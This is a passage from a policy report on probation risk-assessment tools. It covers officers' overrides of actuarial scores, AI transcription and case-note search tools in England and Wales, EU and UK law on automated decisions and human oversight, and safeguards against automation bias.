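The 2016 comparison is a better answer to the objection that closer supervision prevented arrests. For supervision to explain the results, the extra contact would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly, in three risk bands and for people moved up one, two or three levels. Low-risk people moved up one level averaged only half a contact a month more than those left in place, and those moved to the top level averaged two more, yet both groups had nearly the same arrest rate as people with no override. Officers could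 have matched contact to risk that precisely, but it is simpler to suppose that the people they moved up posed little extra risk to begin with.

Other research gives little reason to expect a large effect from a few more contacts. In the Philadelphia trial, cutting office visits for low-risk people made no significant difference to new offending. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016) similarly concluded in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* that a federal policy on supervising low-risk people had changed officers' practice without compromising community safety. The defence is more plausible for people moved up because of a sexual offence, since most of them received treatment as well as appointments.

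An officer who visits often is also more likely to discover a new crime, which would raise the arrest rate of people moved to a higher risk level and make the override look better than it was. Leaving out arrests for breaking conditions removes only the most obvious part of this effect. Close supervision can also lower the arrest rate, because it uncovers more broken conditions, and someone who goes back to prison for missing appointments has less opportunity to be arrested for a burglary.

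A service could separate these effects with a trial. When officers asked to move low-risk people up for discretionary reasons, it could grant half of the requests at random, exempting anyone who posed an immediate danger. Outcomes for the people who were not moved up would show how risky the officers' choices were without the extra supervision. Comparing them with the people who were moved up would show what the supervision achieved. Without such a trial, the federal results are good evidence that overrides did not identify people who went on to be arrested more often, but weaker evidence that those people would have done equally well without the extra attention.

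### Fear of blame

Nearly all overrides raise the risk level, which suggests that they reflect more than unusual facts. Such facts should also lower the level fairly often, since a stroke or a steady partner can reduce a person's risk, just as falling in with old friends can increase it. Fear of blame is an obvious possible explanation. Thornton's practitioners described it, and Oleson and colleagues suspected it in federal officers. If an officer supervises a harmless man twice as often as necessary, the man may lose some working hours and some privacy, but his case will still be recorded as a success.

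The same fear would give officers a reason to override low scores but follow high ones, because they can point to the tool if anyone questions a high score. Federal officers behaved this way, overriding the scores of about one in eight low-risk people and almost no high-risk people. An officer can therefore seem independent of the tool in one case and deferential in the next, but have the same motive in both.

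Requiring a supervisor's approval and written reasons may do little to stop officers from raising the risk level out of fear of blame. The supervisor would share the blame if the person committed a serious offence, so has the same reason to approve an increase and question a reduction. Written reasons are meant to produce defensible decisions, which a reviewer would find reasonable given what the officer knew at the time, whatever happened later. That is a good standard, but a frightened officer can meet it even when the decision is wrong, by choosing the higher level and writing at length about the person's drug use.

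None of the override studies measured fear directly, and it isn't the only explanation for the pattern. All four federal policy grounds are reasons for concern, so policy overrides would lean upwards even if officers felt no fear. Officers made some overrides because of workload. They may also be cautious because their service wants them to be. But nine in ten discretionary overrides in the low/moderate band also raised the risk level, which the policy did not require. Researchers could look for fear more directly by comparing override rates in one office before and after a notorious local crime. If upward overrides jumped while the caseload stayed the same, the officers would be reacting to the news.

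Cohen and colleagues warn that if overrides were banned, officers might change the answers to get the level they want, or supervise low-risk people closely whatever their assessed level. They prefer to keep overrides but use them sparingly. Developers of these tools have suggested a maximum of 10 per cent of cases, or even 2 or 3 per cent, but nobody has worked out the best rate. With a low rate, officers could still override the wrong cases.

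### Differences by race and sex

In the 2016 study, officers overrode the risk level for 11 per cent of white people and 6 per cent of Black people, and for 10 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women. Most of the difference came from policy overrides, and the sexual offence rule accounts for much of it. In the larger study, white people were 35 per cent of the caseload but 68 per cent of those whose level was changed under that rule. Women were only 2 per cent of those changed. Discretionary overrides, where an officer's own attitudes can have more influence, occurred at nearly equal rates in the 2016 study: 3.1 per cent for white people and 2.8 per cent for Black people, and 2.9 per cent for men and 3.1 per cent for women.

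Equal override rates do not prove equal treatment, because these figures are not adjusted for original risk level, and low-risk people were the most likely to receive an override. If one group has a smaller share of low-risk people, officers who treated everyone alike would override its members' scores less often overall. Similar overall rates could therefore hide a higher override rate in that group among people with the same score.

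Orton and colleagues found that override use in Ontario varied with both race and gender. An earlier Ontario study compared 1,692 Aboriginal people with 24,758 others and found that overrides significantly reduced accuracy in both groups. Officers sometimes defend overrides as a way to correct a tool that fits a minority badly. Overrides could do that in principle, but on average they did not in this study.

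To find out whether officers hold one group to a stricter standard, researchers would need to look at people who started with the same score and whom officers moved to a higher risk level, then compare their later arrests by race. If the Black people were arrested less often than the white people, officers had probably moved them up on weaker evidence. But heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could hide that difference.

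## Transcription, summary and search tools that shape what officers read

An officer can only correct a score if they know something the formula has missed. Officers with busy caseloads often learn it from case notes, many of them written by colleagues. Officers in England and Wales now have AI tools that draft these notes and help them find the relevant ones. These tools can affect a risk rating even though they don't produce it. If a summary leaves out that a man has started drinking again, or a search misses the note that mentions it, the next officer may answer the assessment questions differently and give him a lower score.

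### From a recorded meeting to a case note

The Ministry of Justice and HMPPS developed Justice Transcribe for officers to use in meetings with the people they supervise. According to the government page *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and language software then writes a case note from it. The Ministry of Justice's online progress report, *AI Action Plan Explorer*, says over 12,000 officers have Justice Transcribe. The tool summarised more than 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026.

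Suppose that Marcus, the invented burglar from Leeds, has been under supervision for six months and has stopped drinking. At one meeting he mentions that he saw his former partner with another man, and that he has had a few beers most nights since. An error could enter his record at several points:

1. The software transcribes the recording. It might miss a mumbled remark, or turn "I didn't go round there" into "I did go round there".
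2. It condenses half an hour of talk into a short summary. The summary might cover his job, his flat and "some upset about a past relationship", but leave out the beer.
3. The officer reads the summary and saves it as the case note. Because they remember the meeting, they may not notice that the note lacks something they already know.
4. Some months later a new officer takes over and updates the assessment, partly from the notes. They see no sign of drinking and don't ask about it.

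The fuller version of the CSRP, the predictor of serious reoffending, counts alcohol misuse, so the omission could lower Marcus's score. It would also affect the judgement that is supposed to correct the score, because the new officer would have less reason to ask the police about Marcus's former partner, and so less reason to think the score too low.

Rewording can also matter, especially for ratings of attitudes, where the evidence is often a person's choice of words. Ryan, the invented man who sold stolen phones, said that the shop was insured and nobody got hurt. A summary might turn this into "Ryan minimised the offence" or "Ryan reflected on the impact of the offence". Two officers who read the same summary would probably give him the same rating, which would count as an improvement in a study of consistency. But both ratings would rest on the software's interpretation of a remark neither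 officer had heard.

An officer who writes up several meetings at the end of the day will forget things, and a transcript may well preserve more. But writing the note requires the officer to decide what mattered in the meeting, which is part of assessing the person. An officer who starts from a draft is checking a selection the software has already made, and may be slower to notice what it left out.

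The Ministry of Justice is also piloting a version in the courts, where the tool drafts notes from recorded interviews. The officer reviews the notes and uses them as one of several sources for the pre-sentence report, so an uncorrected mistake could reach the judge. The Ministry announced a study of how Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards required for Crown Court transcripts, which the Ministry currently buys from contractors.

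The officer may also be working from other people's summaries. The Leveson Review of the criminal courts recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files, as McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out. This could leave less information for the officer who writes the pre-sentence report. If a police summary leaves out an earlier call from Marcus's former partner, even a perfect record of the probation interview will not replace that information.

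### How the Ministry estimated the time saved

The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* reports that the Ministry and HMPPS piloted the tool in 2025 and gave it to all officers between February and March 2026. It announces a case study the Office published that October, *Productivity improvement*, which offers the project as a practical example for other public bodies.

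The Ministry of Justice reported that the pilot had cut note-taking time by 75 per cent. It quoted an officer who had seen ten people in one day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before going home at 8pm. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues put the reduction at 50 per cent.

The Ministry of Justice calculates its national totals by multiplying the number of summarised meetings by ten minutes, a figure HMPPS's workforce team supplied as a "broad operational assumption". The totals, published in a series of short releases called *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), are not based on timing officers at work.

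| Period starting 7 October 2025 | Meetings summarised | Hours saved, at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| To 12 February 2026 | over 150,000 | 25,000 |
| To 2 June 2026 | over 800,000 | 133,333 |
| To 29 July 2026 | over 1,200,000 | 200,000 |

Each release states that the total is illustrative and does not account for the length or type of meeting, how officers use the tool, or the quality of the summaries. However, the Ministry of Justice's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes David Lammy, as Deputy Prime Minister, describing the first total as 25,000 hours saved.

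The larger figure of 450,000 hours a year, which the National Audit Office repeats as the departments' estimate, is a forecast. According to the Ministry of Justice's June release, it is based on assumptions about how many officers use the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time each summary saves. If the forecast also assumes ten minutes saved per meeting, it implies 2.7 million meetings a year. Between early June and mid-September 2026, officers were summarising about 2.5 million meetings a year, so the assumption about use looks reasonable, but the ten-minute saving is doubtful.

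The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* converts the forecast saving of 450,000 hours into "18,750 calendar days", using 24-hour days, not working hours. Divided among 12,000 officers, the saving would be 37.5 hours each, or about one working week a year. That would be a small gain, but a welcome one in a service so short of qualified staff.

The time saved also depends on how carefully officers check. If a note used to take 20 minutes to write and checking a draft properly takes 10, a careful officer saves 10 minutes, while one who accepts the draft unread saves almost 20. If a service judges the tool by hours saved, the officers who check least will look the most productive.

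A tool that saves time for one person can also create work for another. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire police used AI to draft witness statements. The officers who took the statements had less work, but the disclosure officer and prosecutors had to disclose every version the tool produced, which gave them more. In probation, the extra work could fall on whoever takes over a case and has to sort out an unclear note.

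### Whether the summaries affect judgement

Staff seem to like Justice Transcribe. By June 2026 they had left more than 63,000 reviews in the application, averaging 4.7 stars out of 5, though the Ministry cautions that the reviews were voluntary and may not represent all users. The National Audit Office lists better notes and better engagement among the benefits, also based on what staff reported. These opinions are useful evidence about whether the tool is convenient, but they can't account for omissions in the summaries that officers haven't noticed.

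The Ministry's data releases and the National Audit Office's announcement do not report how often summaries contain errors, how often officers correct them, or whether officers who use the tool assign different risk levels. The HM Prison and Probation Service progress page records "no reported incidents" after the national launch of four digital services, including this one. That is reassuring about breakdowns and security, but it is weak evidence about missing facts because an omission has to be noticed before it can be reported.

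AI note-taking could improve officers' judgement. An officer who isn't writing may listen better, notice that the person on probation looks tired and ask why. The Independent Sentencing Review, which reported to the government in May 2025, used this argument about engagement to support AI note-taking. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues think the opposite is also possible, and that taking notes by hand may help some officers engage with the person. A recording might also make people more guarded about drinking or a former partner, and then even a perfect summary would contain less information.

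A fairly simple study could measure some of this. With the consent of everyone involved, researchers could record meetings and randomly assign half of the officers to write their own notes and half to use the tool. Independent reviewers would list every fact in each recording that is relevant to risk and count how many appear correctly in the note. Other officers would assess the person from the note alone, and researchers would compare the risk levels they assigned with those assigned by officers who had heard the recording. To test how well officers check the tool's drafts, the researchers could insert a false sentence into some of them and count how many officers removed it. They would have to keep these altered notes out of real records.

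British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools in a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. As of September 2026, the Ministry's progress report still listed Justice Transcribe's entry as in progress. By then, the tool had helped produce a large part of the record that officers will read for years.

### Canada's trial with prisoners' files

A *Toronto Star* report summarised in June by Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) said that Correctional Service Canada was testing a similar AI drafting system to help write criminal profile reports, which staff prepare when someone enters a federal prison. The consulting firm Accenture ran the pilot under a $123,000 contract, using anonymised or synthetic data in a test environment. A spokesperson said the system had not been used in any operational setting.

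The Canadian tool extracts information from existing documents that the member of staff may never have read. To check the draft properly, they would have to go through those documents, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. Officers can check a Justice Transcribe note against memory, because the tool creates it from a conversation they have just had.

Jennifer Evans, an AI analyst quoted in the report, argued that errors in these profiles would be hard to detect and would spread, and that the human checking needed to catch them could cancel out the gains. Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned that the system could accurately copy an outdated or wrong entry from an old file, and that the mistake could then affect a prisoner's classification or parole. Checking the draft against the file would not catch this kind of error, because the two would match.

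Synthetic files are useful for testing because the researchers know exactly what they put in them and can count what the draft omits or invents. Real files are messier, with duplicate entries, bad scans and reports that contradict each other, so a tool could do well on synthetic files but struggle with real ones. The Correctional Service expected to finish its evaluation by the end of June and had made no final decision when Aydoğan Ağlarcı's article appeared.

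### Searching case notes by meaning

Even a complete set of notes is of limited use if the officer can't find the important one. Probation staff in England and Wales add more than 40 million contact logs a year to Delius, the case record system, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026). Since 2021, officers had been able to search these logs for exact words, but a search for "smoking" would miss a colleague's note about cigarettes. Officers therefore often ran several similar searches in a row, which the developers called "search flurries".

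In October 2025, the service added a search that works by meaning as well as by exact words. Software of this kind converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the officer's search term in the same way and returns the notes whose numbers are closest. A search for "fire" can therefore find notes that mention "arson" or "burn". The new search also handles spelling mistakes and probation acronyms such as MAPPA better.

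An officer who has just taken over Marcus's case might now search for "alcohol" and find a three-year-old note that he "was on the cans again". An exact-word search would have missed it, and few officers have time to read three years of entries. The officer could use the note to correct a harm level or justify an override.

But the officer still sees only a selection of the notes. Suppose 12 of Marcus's notes bear on his drinking, and the search returns 20 notes, nine of them relevant. The officer can see that 11 results are useless but not that three relevant notes are missing. One of those three might record only that he arrived late and smelled of mints. An experienced officer would understand that at once, but it has little obvious connection with alcohol. Searching by similarity of meaning can also mislead, because "he admits hitting her" and "he denies hitting her" concern the same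 subject in almost the same words, so the search may rank them together.

The search can find only information that someone has recorded. One member of staff told the developers that it was "pretty much instant, if the information is there". If Justice Transcribe leaves the beer out of Marcus's summary, even the best search for "alcohol" will not return that meeting. But summaries that use consistent wording might be easier to search than officers' own abbreviations.

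The Ministry's developers looked for bias before the launch. They used the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether, for example, the software links violence more closely to words for men than to words for women. They also tested the search on 30,000 probation contacts and found no overall evidence of systematic bias. That makes one kind of unfairness less likely, but it doesn't show how many relevant notes an officer will miss.

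The developers acknowledged that they had trouble measuring time savings. Officers searched much more often, but the share of time lost to flurries of searches and the average gap between searches changed only a little. The team therefore watched staff do real searches and asked them about the experience. In most cases the new search reduced effort, and trust stayed high. Some of the effort shifted to choosing search terms and judging the results, particularly for broad terms, and some acronyms and misspellings still caused problems.

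Flurries were partly a way of checking, although the Ministry treats them mainly as wasted time. An officer who tried "cigarettes" after "smoking" knew that the first search might have missed something. If officers come to trust the new search and stop after one attempt, they will save time even if it missed something. One user praised it because "it cut down that need to have to read everything". The effect on a risk assessment depends on what was in the notes they skipped. The developers measured effort, trust and patterns of use, but they do not report comparing risk assessments made with the old and new searches.

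### What ARNS does now and what is planned

Officers will increasingly use these tools inside new systems. In April 2026, HMPPS launched the sentence plan part of ARNS nationally, along with Justice Transcribe, online check-ins and a caseload service called Manage People on Probation. The developers of the Delius search intend to add it to the caseload service.

The launch did not replace OASys in one step. HMPPS's progress page lists only the sentence plan as launched nationally, and its published plans up to 2027 give no date for the rest of ARNS, including the risk assessment. Like OASys, ARNS relies on actuarial data, so it does not in itself introduce a new kind of forecast.

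Officers also prepare for face-to-face meetings by reading online check-ins, in which people on probation answer questions about their wellbeing and support needs. The software compares a video of the person with a photo on file, and an officer verifies the match. The officer learns what the person chose to report, but does not hear their voice and would not notice if they had been drinking.

A larger change, the use of AI-enabled predictive tools for risk assessment, is still a proposal. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, the Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) lists it among the possible uses of AI in probation. The Independent Sentencing Review went further and suggested tools that would analyse behaviour, compliance history and other data to assess whether someone was suitable for a community sentence. Officers could also use these tools to spot warning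 signs and adjust supervision. The review raised the possibility of combining them with facial recognition to track people in public places. It separately proposed an AI assistant that could write rehabilitation plans and predict who would break their conditions.

A year after the action plan, the Ministry's selected case studies included no AI tool for predicting reoffending in probation. The closest was a tool, available to all prisons since 2019, that uses a prisoner's age and previous behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents they will be involved in over the next year. Prisons routinely record violent incidents, but much of the information a probation predictor would need, such as why someone missed an appointment, is in officers' notes.

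The Ministry's Laurium software can already extract structured information from such free-text notes. Since September 2025, analysts have used it to study subjects such as parental imprisonment and treatment requirements, for research and policy rather than to score individuals. But if a future predictor drew on case notes, a summary that recorded Marcus's missed appointment but not the hospital visit that caused it could raise his score directly, and an officer who opened his record to check the score would find the same summary.

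## Legal limits and working practices meant to keep the decision human

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the risk that officers will defer to a score by requiring a person to take part in the decision. European Union law bans some crime predictions made without human involvement, sets stricter rules for most tools that predict reoffending, and limits the decisions a computer can make alone. An officer can follow many of these rules and still accept every score without thinking, so probation services also need working practices that make this less likely.

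### When predicting an offence is illegal

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their behaviour. Recital 42, part of the Act's preamble, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on what they have done, not on a prediction from facts such as their nationality, their debts or the type of car they drive.

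The Dutch inspectors concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the ban does not cover OxRec. The tool seems to fit the description because it predicts reoffending from 13 personal characteristics, including income and neighbourhood, but the officer's final estimate rests on more than this profile. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, also treats a tool that helps probation officers advise on parole as legal, but because the person's conviction already links them to a crime through verifiable facts.

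If an officer copied OxRec's category without considering anything else, the inspectors' reason would no longer hold, but the Commission's still would. Dutch officers also assess suspects who have not been convicted. The Commission's example of young people in police detention suggests that the facts behind an arrest can be enough, although they are weaker grounds than a conviction.

Reoffending tools that are not banned usually count as high-risk under the Act. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, and make it accurate and open to human oversight. The Act exempts some tools for preparatory work only, but never those that profile people. According to the Commission's examples, a program that checks a probation officer's form for blank fields is exempt, and so is one that gathers and pre-sorts convictions and probation reports into a case file. The second exemption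 seems too generous. If the software puts the only report of a man's drinking last in the file, the officer may never read it, and the risk level could change as much as if the formula had been wrong.

### Whether a fixed regression model is AI

These rules apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Dutch probation service argued that OxRec does not meet this definition because it does not keep learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject that argument in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after its launch but does not have to, and most machine-learning systems in use today stopped learning before their launch.

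It is harder to say whether OxRec "infers" anything. The inspectors think it does, because a computer estimated its weights from past cases. The main argument against them is that researchers chose the characteristics and how to combine them, so the computer estimated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, could learn from the data that young people with many convictions form a separate group. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning.

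Bijlsma and colleagues also doubt the inspectors' view that the three Dutch tools for sexual offences are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. The exemption for rules devised by people seems to have been written for things like database filters, and the tools' rules also came from statistical research. Some risk tools can be completed on paper, in which case the Act cannot apply because no machine is involved, so the same calculation could be regulated only when it is done on a computer.

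Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two readings of the definition. The broad reading would bring much of the everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while the narrow one would leave out scores that can affect someone's liberty, a use the Act lists as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading but are not binding, so the EU Court of Justice will have to decide. Until then, the service would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. The chair of the Dutch Data Protection Authority has already named OxRec as an example of AI, and a draft law would make the Authority the supervisor of high-risk systems.

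### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for reoffending tools and other systems on the same list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. The ban on predictions based solely on profiling still applies, however old the system is.

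OxRec has a longer deadline because the service was using it before the high-risk rules started. The inspectors, writing before the amendments, gave the date as 2 August 2030, which matches the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. A European Commission Q&A page gives 31 December 2030 instead, so a service that plans for August will meet either deadline. The Commission may have confused this deadline with the one for certain large EU databases, which is 31 December 2030 in the amended Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

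The extra time also depends on leaving the tool's design largely unchanged. If the Dutch service drops the questions about income and neighbourhood and re-estimates the weights before using OxRec again, a regulator might consider this a significant change in design, and the duties could then apply from December 2027. The rule therefore gives the service a reason to postpone changes that OxRec needs.

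### What human oversight has to include

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do several things, in proportion to the circumstances. The table compares four of these things with what the inspectors found in 2025, when the duty did not yet apply to OxRec.

| What officers must be able to do | What Dutch officers had |
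|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and notice malfunctions | Too little explanation to know for whom it was less reliable |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training that compared their own judgement to a coin toss |
| Interpret the output correctly | A percentage and a category, without the factors behind them |
| Disregard or override the output | Freedom to depart from the category with reasons, but no choice about running the tool |

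The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that officers be able to "remain aware" of it. An officer who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong score when tired. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Dutch software prompted officers for a final judgement immediately after showing the score. A warning in the manual would not have changed that or given an officer with too many cases more time to check.

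### Decisions that draw strongly on a score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal justice bodies. An organisation could try to avoid both rules by having an employee click "approve". The Dutch Data Protection Authority, quoted in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, therefore expects the person who intervenes to be able to judge whether the result is right in the particular case. To do that, they need to know how the algorithm works and how it shapes the final decision.

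In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no recourse, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would deny having made the decision.

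The ruling could apply to probation, where a score also passes from software to an officer and then to a judge. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, whereas Dutch officers departed from OxRec's category in 22 per cent of cases and the judge had other evidence. A general challenge to OxRec on this ground would therefore probably fail. Someone would have a better case if an officer who was unsure of their risk level had used OxRec to settle it, as some officers told the inspectors they did, but they would need to prove that this had happened.

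The GDPR also requires an organisation to assess the privacy risks before it profiles people. The Dutch service had done this for its advisory work as a whole, but without mentioning the algorithms. In a proper assessment, somebody would have had to describe how OxRec affects people, though this might not have exposed the mistakes in the code.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's rules on automated decisions, including those for criminal justice bodies. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and the organisation must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. If such a decision significantly affects someone, that person is generally entitled to learn about it, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

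Marcus, the invented burglar from Leeds, had an officer who interviewed him and persuaded a manager that his score was too low, which is meaningful involvement. At a score of 7 per cent, though, the software would have given him enhanced resources even if the officer had thought he was harmless. HMPPS could reply that the enhanced resources label only allocates staff, and that the officer supplied some of the answers behind the score. That reply is reasonable for a label, but it would be weaker if the score alone determined how often Marcus had to report.

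The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in prisons and probation in 2024. Under the recommendation, AI should support staff without replacing them, and people should have access to human review and a complaints procedure when a decision affects their rights. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues suggest drawing on it, and on a checklist that British police chiefs published in 2025, to write a public checklist for probation. Managers would have to complete this checklist before adopting an AI tool and return to it while the tool was in use. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say OASys is not AI, so the service would need to extend the checklist to ordinary statistical tools to catch an error like the Dutch one.

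### Two courts and two kinds of complaint

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. His pre-sentence report contained high scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he had seen the scores and could check the answers about his record, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

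The court ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Reports must also warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority defendants. These warnings give a judge reason to be careful but don't help the judge decide whether a particular score is too high. They are also the same in every report, so a busy judge can easily learn to skip them.

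In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that nobody had shown that five psychological and risk tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the prison service had broken a law requiring it to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information. The service had known about the concerns for years without investigating them properly. The court did not find that the tools were biased or order the service to stop using them, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

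Ewert's argument suits probation better than Loomis's. Ewert only had to show that the service had failed to check its tools, whereas Loomis had to attack the use of a score in his own sentence, for which the judge could always point to other reasons. But Ewert won a declaration about the service's duty, which did not change his own risk level. His claim also relied on a Canadian statute, so a claimant in another country would need a similar duty in their own law.

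### What a supervised person can find out and contest

Daan, the invented Dutch burglar, receives a report that does not show how much each answer contributed to his score. But OxRec's formula is public, and the GDPR lets him ask for his personal data, which should include the 13 answers. With both, a lawyer could calculate 37 per cent, see 45 on the report and discover that something was wrong. Loomis could not have done this, because COMPAS's weights were secret. However, the service normally has a month to respond to Daan's request, and his hearing might come first.

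Most people cannot use a Cox regression formula. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that giving someone a complex formula does not sufficiently explain an automated decision. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Daan, for example, could be told that without drug misuse he would have scored 26 per cent and been low-risk. He could then argue that smoking cannabis at weekends is not misuse.

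This right applies to automated decisions, so Daan would first have to show that the decision about him was automated. Article 86 of the AI Act may be more useful, because it provides for an explanation of a high-risk system's role even if a human made the decision. A court may still have to determine whether a probation officer's advice to a judge counts as a decision.

Marcus can ask for his data too, and can object if the officer has exaggerated his drinking. But the service can withhold information to protect other people, and the officer rated his harm level high mainly because of his former partner's calls to the police. Telling him about them could put her in danger. He may be able to contest the answer about his drinking, which had little effect on the rating, and never learn the main reason for it. He can complain to the service and then to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, who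 can look at material that he cannot see.

### Recording the officer's view first

Asking officers to enter their own risk category before the score appears is meant to reduce anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including having them decide first. In their online experiment about the nutritional content of meals, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the designs less.

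Nobody in that experiment was a probation officer, and in the Catalan study people seemed to put less effort into a first answer they could revise. Managers could discourage this by reviewing some first answers, as long as they did not punish officers for changing them. The software would also have to hide any running total so that officers do not see the score before forming a view.

This step would take little time. If it took one minute in each of the roughly 43,500 Dutch assessments a year, officers across all three organisations would spend a total of 725 hours a year on it. A written reason would take longer, but there is a case for asking for one whether or not the officer agrees with the tool, because if only disagreement required a reason, agreeing would be less work.

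### Showing which factors drove the score

An officer who can see that drug misuse added 11 percentage points to Daan's score is less likely to raise his risk level again because of the drugs. Showing officers this contribution would address such double counting, which seems common judging by the written reasons for American overrides. The display would need to be built once, and reading it might take a minute or two per case.

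There is less reason to think an explanation would stop officers from following a wrong score. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct.

A better display would also list what the formula ignores, such as Daan's number of previous convictions and his methadone treatment. The weights should appear only after the officer has locked the answers, because otherwise the officer could see which answer to change to get a preferred result.

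### Training on the tool's weak spots

Officers need to know about a tool's weaknesses to allow for them. OxRec's users, for instance, need to know that it underestimates the risk for people with psychosis. General warnings about automation bias are less promising. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who work with automated systems, much of it from aviation, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that experts have it too.

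Practising on cases with wrong scores might lead officers to check scores more carefully. In a laboratory simulation reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience failures of an automated system. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Probation services could build similar exercises from old files, such as a case where the score contradicts the criminal record. A half-day session for 1,000 officers would take about 4,000 working hours, which makes it one of the more expensive safeguards. The service would have to repeat it for new staff and whenever the tool changed.

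### Auditing agreement as well as overrides

Managers review overrides because officers have to justify them. The American federal research shows that such checks can be worthwhile. But an audit of overrides alone misses the wrong scores that officers accepted. If Dutch officers accepted right and wrong categories equally often, such an audit would have missed nearly four-fifths of the wrong ones.

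A second officer could audit agreement with the tool by rating a random sample of files with the score removed. If second officers often chose a different level, and it was usually further from the tool's category, that would suggest the score had influenced the first officers. It would not prove it, because only the first officer met the person. Auditing 400 files a year at two hours each would take 800 hours. There is no good evidence yet that such audits improve later judgements. Miller and Maloney found that staff whose agencies monitored them were more likely to use their tools as intended, but an officer who feels watched may just follow the score more closely.

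### Verifying the software

Testing the code protects against errors that officers cannot see. The Dutch inspectors recommend verifying the software now and after every change. Their own investigation is the best evidence that this works, because they found three faults by comparing the code with the published formula.

Tests can miss errors if the cases are badly chosen. Two of the Dutch errors cancelled out for people with less than six months in custody, so a tester who had picked a man with three months in custody and no drug problem would have got the right answer and might have approved the software. A proper test needs at least one case for every possible answer and for each formula, with results that somebody has calculated separately. For a tool with 13 questions, preparing these tests would probably take one analyst a few days. A computer could then repeat them in seconds, without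 adding to the time an officer spends on a case.
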